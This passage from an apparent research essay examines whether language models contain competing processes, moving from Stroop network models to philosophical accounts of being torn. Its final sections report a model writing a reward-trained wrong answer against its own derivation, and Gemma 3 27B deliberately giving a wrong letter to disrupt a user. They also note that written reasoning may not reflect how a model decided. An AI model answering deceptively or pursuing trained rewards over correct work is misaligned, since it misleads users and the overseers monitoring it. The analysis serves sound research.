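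The energy is the product of the two units' activations, so it depends on how strongly both responses are active, not just on how uncertain the answer is. Two units at 0.9 give an energy of 0.81 and two at 0.1 give 0.01, though the responses are evenly matched in both cases. Next-token probabilities can't express that difference because they must add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities of "Paris" and "The" would therefore measure only output conflict, and a model predicting a fair coin toss would get the highest possible score for two tokens.

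In the Stroop simulation, energy was highest when the word named a different color from its ink. Energy was also high in another network that completed a word beginning with "FI", because "fish", "find" and "fire" all became active. Any of these completions would have been acceptable, so high energy does not imply that a habit is opposing an instruction.

To connect conflict to control, Botvinick and colleagues updated the strength of control after each trial:

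new control = λ × old control + (1 − λ) × (α × conflict + β)

Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly control changes, and α and β set the scale. In an invented example, λ is 0.5, α is 4, β is 1 and the old level of control is 1.5. A conflict of 0.25 raises control to 1.75, and a conflict of 0.09 lowers it to 1.43. In the Stroop model, the new level of control sets the input to the colour-naming unit on the next trial.

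With this loop, the network showed less interference when conflicting trials were common, as people do. Similar loops in other networks reproduced two more findings. People are less distracted by surrounding letters just after a trial on which those letters conflicted with the target, and they respond more slowly and accurately after an error. Psychologists call such adjustments conflict adaptation.

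As the theory predicts, brain scans also show more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region of the frontal lobe, on conflicting Stroop trials, especially when such trials are rare and control should be weak. Botvinick and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the other half of the loop, in which this region adjusts control, is more indirect.

### Adjusting control or learning the odds?

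In some experiments, certain words usually matched their ink colour and others usually conflicted with it, while half of the trials matched overall. People showed more interference for the words that usually matched. A controller that strengthens the whole colour pathway cannot produce this result, because it treats every word alike.

*Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis* (Blais, Robidoux and colleagues, 2007) compared a version of the model in which conflict adjusted the whole colour pathway with one in which it adjusted only the connection for the colour just shown. The table shows how many more processing cycles conflicting trials took than matching ones.

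| What conflict adjusts | Words that usually match | Words that usually conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The whole colour pathway | 164.2 | 163.5 |
| One colour at a time | 191.5 | 161.3 |

Only the second version reproduced the human pattern. But both versions showed more interference when most trials in a list matched, and the effect was almost the same size in each (42.0 and 43.1 cycles). An effect that seems to come from one general controller could therefore be the sum of many small, local adjustments.

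The new version adjusts the processing of the colour, but earlier experiments suggested that the proportion of matching trials changes the influence of the word. Blais and colleagues treat this difficulty in their model as a question about how control works, separate from whether conflict triggers it.

A more basic objection is that people may not be responding to conflict at all. In the design that Blais and colleagues simulated, the word "blue" appeared in red ink on 27 of every 36 occasions. Anyone who learned this could prepare to say "red" on seeing "blue" and so answer quickly on most conflicting trials without any change in control. *Is conflict adaptation an illusion?* (Schmidt, Notebaert and Van Den Bussche, 2015) introduces a collection of 17 articles on this possibility. Sceptics accept that the patterns in the data are real but attribute them to learning which stimuli and responses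 go together. One of the articles reports that such learning fully explains the effects of individual words.

Defenders of conflict adaptation reply that this doesn't explain every case. In another article in the collection, a group that included Blais found that learned pairings were unlikely to explain why interference falls after a conflicting trial, though Schmidt disputed that reading of the data. Tobias Egner suggested that the two sides may be describing one learning mechanism, with conflict adaptation as its more abstract form. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the question was still open.

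This dispute is about the feedback loop and does not affect the 1990 model's explanation of interference, which requires two pathways of unequal strength but no monitor.

### What a single forward pass leaves out

In the 1990 network, each unit averages its input over time, so its activity builds up over many cycles. The number of cycles before a response represents reaction time. A transformer uses the same number of layers for every token, so a difficult answer takes no longer than an easy one unless the model writes more text. The closest equivalent to a delay is a smaller margin between the right answer and the alternatives, which Wang measured with redefined words such as "doctor".

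The conflict in the 1990 network does not depend on gradual build-up, though. Its signals run only forwards, and Cohen and colleagues point out that, with a constant input, its units settle at the same values they would reach in a single forward pass without averaging over time. If the settled network contains a conflict between pathways, a single forward pass could contain one too.

Its response units do not inhibit each other either. The model compares them after the network has computed their activations, and each response accumulates evidence in proportion to its lead over the most active alternative. Softmax similarly compares tokens only after a language model has computed their logits, and it does not change those logits.

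In the 1994 network, by contrast, when "red" becomes more active, it inhibits "green" more, which then inhibits "red" less, so "red" becomes even more active. A transformer can't do this in one pass. Its layers run in sequence, but later layers can't affect earlier ones, even in copy suppression.

Botvinick and colleagues' loop runs from one trial to the next, so a model that answers several questions in one text could have something like it. But at each new position, a layer can use only what the layers before it computed at earlier positions. If a sign of conflict first appeared in layer 25, it could directly influence later answers only from layer 26 onwards. A reasoning model can get around this limit by writing that the word and the ink don't match, because every layer can then use that sentence.

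### Adaptation within one image

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can do the Stroop task. In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Hu (2025) gave 13 open models images containing two colour words and asked for the ink colours in order. When the second word conflicted with its ink colour, 12 of the models gave the correct colour a higher probability if the first word had also conflicted with its ink. The exception, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 VL, answered every question correctly, so the task may have been too easy for it to show an effect.

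The objection about learned pairings is weaker here because the two words in an image shared no colours and the models' weights did not change during the test. But the first answer could still help the model infer the task, since it is part of the text when the model predicts the second colour. If the word "red" appears in blue ink, answering "blue" is consistent only with naming the ink, whereas answering "red" when the ink is red is also consistent with reading the word. Hu accepts that conflict may simply have made the task clearer, in which case the result would support task inference and would not require a conflict monitor.

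Hu also searched InternVL 3.5 4B for features that were more active when both words conflicted with their ink color than when only the second did, and found a group in layers 24 and 25. The table shows how often the model made a Stroop error on a conflicting second word before and after Hu ablated these features.

| First word | Errors before ablation | Errors after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches its ink | 17.5% | 59.2% |
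| Conflicts with its ink | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Ablating the group had little effect when the second word matched its ink, so the group seems to matter most when word and ink conflict. However, it does not seem to be the main source of the adaptation, because errors after the ablation were still only about a third as common when the first word had conflicted with its ink as when it had not.

The results also don't justify calling the group a conflict monitor. In Botvinick and colleagues' theory, a second conflicting trial should produce less conflict than the first, because control has increased. Hu's features were instead more active when both words conflicted. This might reflect stronger control, the additional mismatch in the image, or better evidence about the task. The features were also active in many unrelated contexts and had no clear interpretation. After the ablation, the model sometimes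 repeated the word "ink" instead of naming a colour, so the ablation may have caused some more general damage.

### Larger models and more computation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, tested 47 models on 4,410 problems. These included Stroop images, rows of symbols with a distracting surround, and photographs with misleading labels, such as a tennis racket labelled "skateboard". Average accuracy was 85.2% when the two cues agreed and 56.7% when they conflicted. On harder versions that combined two conflicts, the averages were 63.4% and 29.7%, respectively.

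On the standard Stroop and surrounding-symbol tasks, the gap was large in small models and mostly disappeared in large ones. The researchers compare this with people, who show less interference when they have longer to respond. But by "computation" they mean the number of parameters, not extra steps by the same model. A large model and a small one have separate weights and may solve the problem in different ways, so the result doesn't show a conflict being gradually resolved inside any one model.

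On the harder versions, small models performed at chance. Larger ones did better than chance when the cues agreed but worse than chance when they conflicted. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of real conflict processing rather than a superficial shortcut. Yet a model that simply answered with the distracting cue would show the same pattern, since it would be right when the cues agreed and wrong when they didn't. We therefore cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a model with this pattern ever computed the right answer.

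The researchers also observe that Cohen and colleagues built control units into their network by hand, while vision-language models show similar effects without hand-built units. They suggest that control can emerge from ordinary training. That is possible, but interference alone is not evidence of control, and training might have produced specialised control components that a behavioural test cannot detect.

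### Strong words and weak colours

*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) connected the strength of the two cues to a model's internal representations. The study started with CLIP, which represents images and captions as vectors and scores how well they match. On images where word and ink conflicted, CLIP picked the right caption for the word 97.8% of the time, but for the ink only 20%. When meaningless strings of letters replaced the words, about 78% of its answers matched the ink. CLIP can therefore detect the ink colour, but a readable colour word usually prevents it from choosing the right caption for it.

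The researchers then edited CLIP's image vectors. To change "red" into "blue", for example, they subtracted a pattern typical of the word or ink color red and added the matching pattern for blue. Edits to the word made the new caption fit better than the old one in every case, while edits to the ink did so in 37% of cases. The word patterns were about twice as large as the ink patterns (average lengths of 6.4 and 3.0) and differed more from one another.

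This resembles the difference in pathway strength in the 1990 network, but a strong direction in a vector is not necessarily a process. CLIP is also not a language model and has no next-token distribution. Teker and colleagues did not report whether changing the word left the ink's contribution intact, so their results do not show that the two can be adjusted separately. They say their method probably underestimates how far the ink's contribution can be edited, because their patterns may miss colour information that is more spread out.

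Six models that generate text also tended to answer with the word, although the question, "What color is the word in this image?", was deliberately ambiguous. Only LLaVA named the ink more often than the word. Qwen2-VL-7B named the right ink in 60.0% of conflicting images when asked a clearer question, but in only 31.1% when a longer prompt told it to ignore the written word. Mentioning the word may have drawn attention to it, as Rana's bans sometimes seemed to do, but the prompts also differed in other ways. Across nine other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%.

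A fixed difference in strength between word and ink cannot explain such a wide range. In the 1990 model's terms, the wording must also affect something like the task-demand units. The wording could equally be changing which task the model infers. The models are small and date from 2022 to 2024, and Wang and colleagues found that 37 of 43 models named the ink about as well as they read the word, so the bias towards words is probably weaker in newer systems.

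### What makes the conflict literal

The older networks contain conflict in two different senses, and the table separates the features on which each depends.

| Feature | 1990 network | 1994 network with the 2001 monitor | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pathways to a shared response | Built in | Built in, with feedback between layers | Not established for context and memory |
| Internal state that the instruction sets and that biases the pathways | Built in | Built in | Found in some models |
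| Gradual settling | Yes, but the end state matches a single sweep | Yes | Not within one pass |
| Responses inhibit each other | No | Yes | No |
| Measured conflict changes later control | No | Yes | Possible across tokens, but not shown |

The 1990 network has process conflict. Each pathway can produce a response on its own, and no connections run between the two before they reach the response units. Changing the word from "green" to "red" therefore does not affect the colour pathway. When the word names a different colour from the ink, the pathways support incompatible responses, and the task-demand units help determine which response the network gives. This conflict does not require feedback, mutual inhibition or a monitor, so a transformer's single pass does not rule it out.

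In the 1994 network, the responses compete more directly, because each reduces the other's activity until one dominates. A transformer has no equivalent within a single pass. The network's two processes are also harder to tell apart, because signals from the response units travel back down the pathways, so changing the word can alter activity in the colour pathway too. To separate the processes, a researcher would have to cut some connections or hold them fixed.

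There is stronger evidence that language models contain a state like the task-demand units, such as the direction Minder and colleagues found in Llama, than that they contain separate pathways. Cohen and colleagues knew their network had two pathways because they built the connections themselves. In a transformer, every head and layer writes to the same residual stream, so researchers have to change one part of the computation and test whether any other part stays the same.

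## If parts of the network compete, is the model itself in conflict?

In Cohen and colleagues' 1990 Stroop network, two pathways support incompatible responses, but it would be odd to call the network torn. A person holding a cup of coffee can be torn between finishing it and saving it for a guest. But whether or not they are torn, the muscles that bend their elbow pull against the muscles that straighten it, which keeps the cup steady.

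Opposing parts are therefore not enough for agent conflict, the kind of conflict a person is in when they are torn. Philosophers disagree about what else is needed and whether facts about the parts could ever provide it.

### Explaining people and explaining their parts

Daniel Dennett introduced the distinction between personal and subpersonal levels in *Content and Consciousness* (1969). Personal explanations are about people and their sensations, beliefs, desires and activities, while subpersonal ones are about brains and nervous systems. In one of Dennett's examples, once we have said that a woman is in pain, knows where it hurts and moved because of it, we have said all we can in personal terms, and any further explanation has to be about nerves.

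Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, defends this early version of the distinction. Hornsby argues that an explanation that gives someone's reasons is complete in its own terms, and that an account of internal machinery cannot explain the same thing. Hornsby adds that the distinction is more than one between wholes and parts, because reasons show why an action made sense. The motion of a gas's molecules explains its pressure, but the descriptions of the gas and of its molecules are both impersonal.

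Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, argues more modestly that the distinction is between two kinds of psychological explanation. A personal explanation cites earlier events, such as the beliefs and desires that led to an action, much as a thrown stone explains why a window broke. A subpersonal explanation shows how a thing's capacity arises from the simpler capacities of its parts, much as the structure of glass explains how it shatters. Both kinds may refer to the same internal states, so the distinction does not by itself divide states into personal and subpersonal. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) builds on Drayson's work but applies the distinction primarily to descriptions and only derivatively to explanations.

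On either reading, finding one head that makes "Paris" more likely and another that makes it less likely doesn't show that the model is torn, just as tense muscles don't show that a person is. The readings differ over what further research could achieve. If Hornsby is right, we couldn't learn the model's reasons, if it had any, even from a complete account of the heads. If Drayson is right, two opposing states inside the network might be the same states we describe as the model's reasons, but showing this would take a separate argument.

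### The part-whole fallacy

A stronger objection is that it makes no sense to attribute psychological conflict to parts. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) call it a "mereological fallacy" to say of a part what makes sense only of the whole. Just as an aeroplane's engines don't fly, they argue, a person's brain doesn't think or decide. They trace the point to Aristotle, who remarked that saying the soul is angry is like saying that it weaves or builds. They allow some exceptions, such as saying that a leg hurts.

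By this standard, it is a mistake to say that a memory head "wants" the answer to be "Paris". The objection does not rule out component conflict, because raising a token's score is not a psychological act. It does not rule out process conflict either, provided that "computing an answer" means only producing one, as a slide rule does.

Bennett and Hacker would not accept agent conflict in the whole model either. They hold that attributing psychological properties to computers is a mistake, though not a part-whole fallacy. They follow Wittgenstein, who held that psychological words apply only to human beings and to what behaves like them. A chatbot behaves like a person in conversation but in few other ways, so someone could accept Wittgenstein's principle and still disagree with Bennett and Hacker about chatbots.

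Dennett replies, in a passage Bennett and Hacker quote, that parts of the brain do things so much like guessing and deciding that we can stretch the words to cover them. He says a young child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor, and part of a brain can sort of believe that a door is open. Bennett and Hacker answer that the child can point to her father's office and reply to questions, which no part of a brain can do. They add that by Dennett's standard a brain would also be a sort of ocean, because it has waves. *The Nonsense View*, a book chapter on this dispute, argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by its own standards.

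Even if we accept Dennett's stretched vocabulary, it describes only the parts of the network, and parts can conflict without the whole being in conflict. For example, two clerks may disagree about a refund even though their company has a settled refund policy.

### How parts could add up to a torn person

Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, have a better answer. In the philosopher William Lycan's version, quoted by Drayson, to be in a mental state is to have the right state of affairs among one's subsystems. These subsystems are less intelligent than the person, and their own subsystems are less intelligent still, until only mechanical operations remain. The theory therefore does not explain a mind by assuming another mind inside it.

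A functionalist can agree with Bennett and Hacker that only the whole person is torn, and add that being torn consists in a certain kind of opposition among the person's parts. The two desires about the coffee are opposed in this way because each can affect what the person notices, says and decides, whereas the muscles in the arm are not, because nothing weighs their pulls as considerations. If functionalism is true, process conflict could amount to agent conflict in a language model with the right organisation.

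In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, the philosopher Donald Davidson describes what that organisation might be. Someone who has promised to be in Addis Ababa and in Bora Bora on the same day has good reasons for two incompatible actions. We can explain this ordinary conflict without dividing the person's mind, because the person can weigh both promises and choose.

Acting against the result of the weighing is harder to explain. In Davidson's example, a man throws a fallen branch from a park path into a hedge. On the way home, he worries that it is sticking out and could hurt someone. He judges that, all things considered, it isn't worth going back. He also accepts that he should act on such judgements, but he goes back anyway.

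The man weighed his desire to move the branch as a reason, and other reasons outweighed it. The desire then caused him to ignore his principle of following his best judgement, although it was not a reason against that principle. One person's desire often affects another person in this way. If I grow a beautiful flower to lure you into my garden, my desire causes your visit without being your reason for it. Davidson concludes that we can explain the man's action only if his mind has partly independent divisions that affect each other similarly. Each division needs its own fairly consistent set of beliefs and desires, but the divisions can overlap, and none of them has to be a little agent.

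This sets a high standard for language models. The suppressing heads in GPT-2 small have no supporting beliefs or desires. If we describe what pushed the model towards "Paris" only as a force, such as a contribution to a logit, the result is in Davidson's terms "non-rational" rather than irrational. An override would resemble the man's return to the park only if the model had concluded that it should obey the ban and then said "Paris" for reasons it had already weighed in reaching that conclusion.

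Davidson also sees a limit to how far we can divide a mind. He argues that we can identify someone's beliefs only by assuming that most of them are consistent and true, so the more inconsistency we attribute to a person, the weaker our grounds for saying they have beliefs at all. If a model's answers change with every rewording of the question, it may be better to conclude that it has no settled view than that it has two conflicting ones.

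### Who would be torn?

Agent conflict requires something that is in conflict, and a language model offers several candidates. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares them in detail. It sets aside the hardware because one chip can serve many conversations at once and one conversation can move between data centres. The table shows what being in conflict would involve for four other candidates.

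| Candidate | What it is | What conflict would require |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The function fixed by the architecture and weights | Opposing tendencies in the same weights, even if no single conversation contains both |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | Both sides present in that conversation |
| Instance-persona | The part of a conversation in which one persona is active | Both sides belonging to that persona |
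| Model-persona | The mechanisms behind one persona, in every conversation | The same, but across conversations |

The weights are the least plausible candidate for being in conflict. They can produce a pacifist character in one conversation and a warlord in another, but that doesn't put them in conflict, just as owning books by both wouldn't put a library in conflict.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a model that has only been pretrained is best seen as a simulator, which has no beliefs or goals of its own but plays characters that appear to have them. It also isn't fixed on one character. They compare this to a game of 20 questions in which a chatbot has to think of an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

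On this view, output conflict may be uncertainty about which character to simulate. If a model gives "Paris" 50% and "The" 45%, the probability may be split between a careless character and an obedient one, neither of whom is in conflict. Even when a character agonises over a choice, the simulator need not be in conflict, just as an actor playing Hamlet may be sure what to do next. Shanahan and colleagues accept that the difference between playing an agent and being one begins to look "a little moot" once the system can send emails, but even then the agent would be the character rather than the simulator.

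Beckmann and Butlin reply that some characters are more stable than this picture suggests. They describe experiments in which researchers had three models play 275 roles and compared the activations. The roles differed mainly in how close they were to the usual helpful assistant. In Gemma 2 27B, four directions in the activations accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. In a conversation designed to make a model claim to be conscious, the activations drifted steadily away from the assistant, and the claims stopped when the researchers prevented the drift.

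This kind of drift is still not agent conflict. If the subject is the virtual instance, one mind has changed its character, and if it is the instance-persona, one mind has replaced another. Neither case requires a mind to have conflicting motives at any moment. Beckmann and Butlin also cite a finding by Gilg and colleagues that a single direction tracks how much the current persona likes a task. The value along this direction is high for creative writing and low for phishing emails when the assistant is active, but high for phishing emails when an "evil" persona is active. In that experiment, the two personas' preferences alternated along the same direction instead of opposing each other.

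### What an assistant wants

Goldstein and Lederman, whose account Beckmann and Butlin summarise, approach the question through interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. They think instances of a model meet this standard, but the model as a whole does not. They describe an instance's desires as "HHH+0", meaning that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and otherwise pursues goals the prompt supplies.

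On this account, an override might involve a conflict of reasons when the instance's desires favour different responses. When "Paris" is banned, answering "the city on the Seine" is helpful, honest and harmless, so the instance has no reason to break the ban. If it does, it has failed to do something that all its desires favour. There is more of a conflict when a user insists on an answer from a document that contains a falsehood, since helpfulness favours the document's answer and honesty may favour the truth. The clearest case is a harmful request, where helpfulness and harmlessness favour different responses.

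On an interpretationist view, an instance has conflicting desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour better than any simpler attribution, even if one process computes the whole distribution. Someone who holds the single-distribution view could therefore accept that the instance is in conflict while denying that it contains competing processes. Other philosophers also require internal states that function as beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines both internal representations and dispositions to act.

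### Three conditions and a test case

These arguments suggest three conditions for agent conflict:

1. Both sides bear on the reasons of the same subject, whether that is an instance or a persona.
2. The subject can register that the two sides are opposed.
3. The opposition affects how the subject deliberates, and not only the probabilities of one token.

The first condition excludes the muscles and the changes of persona. The second distinguishes being in conflict from having incompatible tendencies, which a person might never notice. The third excludes a model predicting a coin toss.

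The best test case comes from the training of Claude Opus 4.6. In the model's system card, a report published in 2026, Anthropic describes a behaviour it calls "answer thrashing". In one example, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It repeatedly worked out from −½S = −12 that S = 24, but kept writing 48. It wrote that this was an accident, then that a demon had possessed it, and then that its fingers were possessed. Finally, it derived 24 once more and answered 48.

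The model seems to have answered 48 because training had rewarded that answer, based on a wrong answer key. Anthropic traced the answer to a feature that promotes "48" and was already active while the model processed the problem. A tool that describes activations in words interpreted the model's state at that point as recognising a classic problem with a standard answer of 48.

Such episodes are rare, and Anthropic did not see this kind of distress in ordinary pilot use. *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of part of the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports them in about 0.01% of transcripts, roughly 70% less often than for Opus 4.6. In one example, the model repeatedly typed a different variable name from the one it meant to type. These episodes resemble failures to follow an explicit instruction in structure, since a response learned in training displaces one that the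 model has worked out from the prompt.

### Are both sides the model's reasons?

The algebra is a reason to answer 24. Past rewards explain why the model writes 48, but they are not evidence that the area is 48, so they seem to be an example of what Davidson describes as a mental cause that is not a reason. The model's own description, however, is closer to Davidson's Medea Principle, named after the character who begs her own hand not to kill her children. On that principle, an alien force overwhelms the will. Davidson points out that such an act would not be intentional, so it would not count as acting against one's better judgement.

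A sceptic can use this to deny that the condition is met. Drayson describes the philosopher Stephen Stich's distinction between beliefs, which we can use in reasoning and speech, and more isolated states, such as our stored knowledge of grammar, which we cannot. In Anthropic's published excerpt, the model's explanations mention an accident, a demon and its fingers, but never remembering an answer. If the model could not use that memory in its reasoning, writing 48 was more like having a tic than giving in to a temptation.

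It is also possible that the model stored "48" as a fact about the problem. The conflict would then be an ordinary one between two pieces of evidence, a memory and a calculation. To find out, researchers could ask the model in a separate conversation whether it recognises the problem and what the usual answer is. If it could report the stored answer and take it into account, the memory would be much closer to a belief.

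*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If this is right, the model's complaint about 48 does not state that anything is wrong. Beckmann and Butlin, by contrast, point to intention-like states in the same family of models. When Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the line began and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

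### Does the model register the opposition?

The model correctly wrote that it kept writing 48. But it could have learned this by reading its own earlier text, which contained both the derivation of 24 and the repeated 48s. A sceptic will say that any careful reader of the transcript could have made the same complaint.

The internal evidence partly supports the sceptic. The model called the 48 an accident, but in the trace a feature had been promoting that number since the problem statement. The model correctly described what it was doing but was wrong about why. This alone doesn't disqualify it, since people are often wrong about their own motives. Davidson says that how to understand a person is a problem for that person as well as for others.

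Anthropic also found that a feature for panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing. The feature was also active in many other long pieces of reasoning that expressed no distress, so it is not a specific sign that the model had detected a conflict. Anthropic's audit score for "internal conflict" doesn't help much either. Another model assigns that score after reading transcripts, so it measures the conflict expressed in the text.

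A better test would hold the text fixed and change the internal state. Beckmann and Butlin did something like this in a small experiment with Qwen 3 32B. They took a conversation in which the model had come to present itself as conscious and, without changing the text, shifted the stored activations at the model's own earlier words towards the assistant, by about 15% in 16 layers. When asked ten times who it was, the original model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited model called itself a language model every time.

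The result is preliminary and concerns identity rather than conflict, but it shows that what a model writes about itself can depend on its earlier internal states as well as on the text. Researchers could weaken the feature behind the 48 and leave the earlier slips in the transcript. If the complaints continued as before, the model was probably responding to the slips in the text. If the complaints faded, the sceptic's position would be harder to defend.

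### Is it deliberation?

Answer thrashing continues over many tokens, so it involves more than one evenly split distribution. A sceptic could reply that a series of split distributions could produce the same text. For example, the model might give "48" a probability of 50% each time it has to state the answer. Each slip would then make an exclamation and a correction more likely, and text full of corrections may make further slips more likely because such text tends to continue that way.

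The opposition affects deliberation only if what the model writes about the conflict changes how the model resolves it. In the triangle example, the model still answered 48 after several corrections, so what it wrote had not changed the outcome. *Answer Thrashing* reports that the model usually recovers in the end, but this might be because it has recognised the problem or only because it has had more attempts.

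Jonathan Birch raises a more basic doubt, arguing that only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one pass through the network to the next, which is too little for any lasting subject. If he is right, nothing exists for long enough to deliberate. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention also carries internal states forward from earlier positions, such as the plan to end a line with "rabbit".

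*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a test in which a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer would help build a biological weapon, and demands a one-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then added an explanation. In one reply, it wrote that its answer was also a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's goal. The paper suggests that Gemma "wanted" (the paper's quotation marks) both to refuse and to obey the demand for a single letter.

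This case meets the first condition better than the triangle does, because the assistant is supposed to care about both avoiding harm and following instructions. But the explanation came after the letter, so it cannot have been the deliberation that produced the letter. In Camassa and Shiller's test, Hermes-4 70B reasoned first but then answered "EU", contradicting its own conclusion. Smith and colleagues warn that written reasoning is useful for monitoring a model but does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

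They also suggest a way to tell a reflex from a choice. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the second explanation is more likely. Researchers could change the reasons on each side of Gemma's dilemma, for instance by making the harm trivial or by allowing a full-sentence answer. If the model was weighing those reasons, it should answer correctly when little is at stake and refuse openly when the format permits it. If it still gave a wrong letter followed by an explanation, the sceptic could reasonably call the behaviour a trained response to alarming words.
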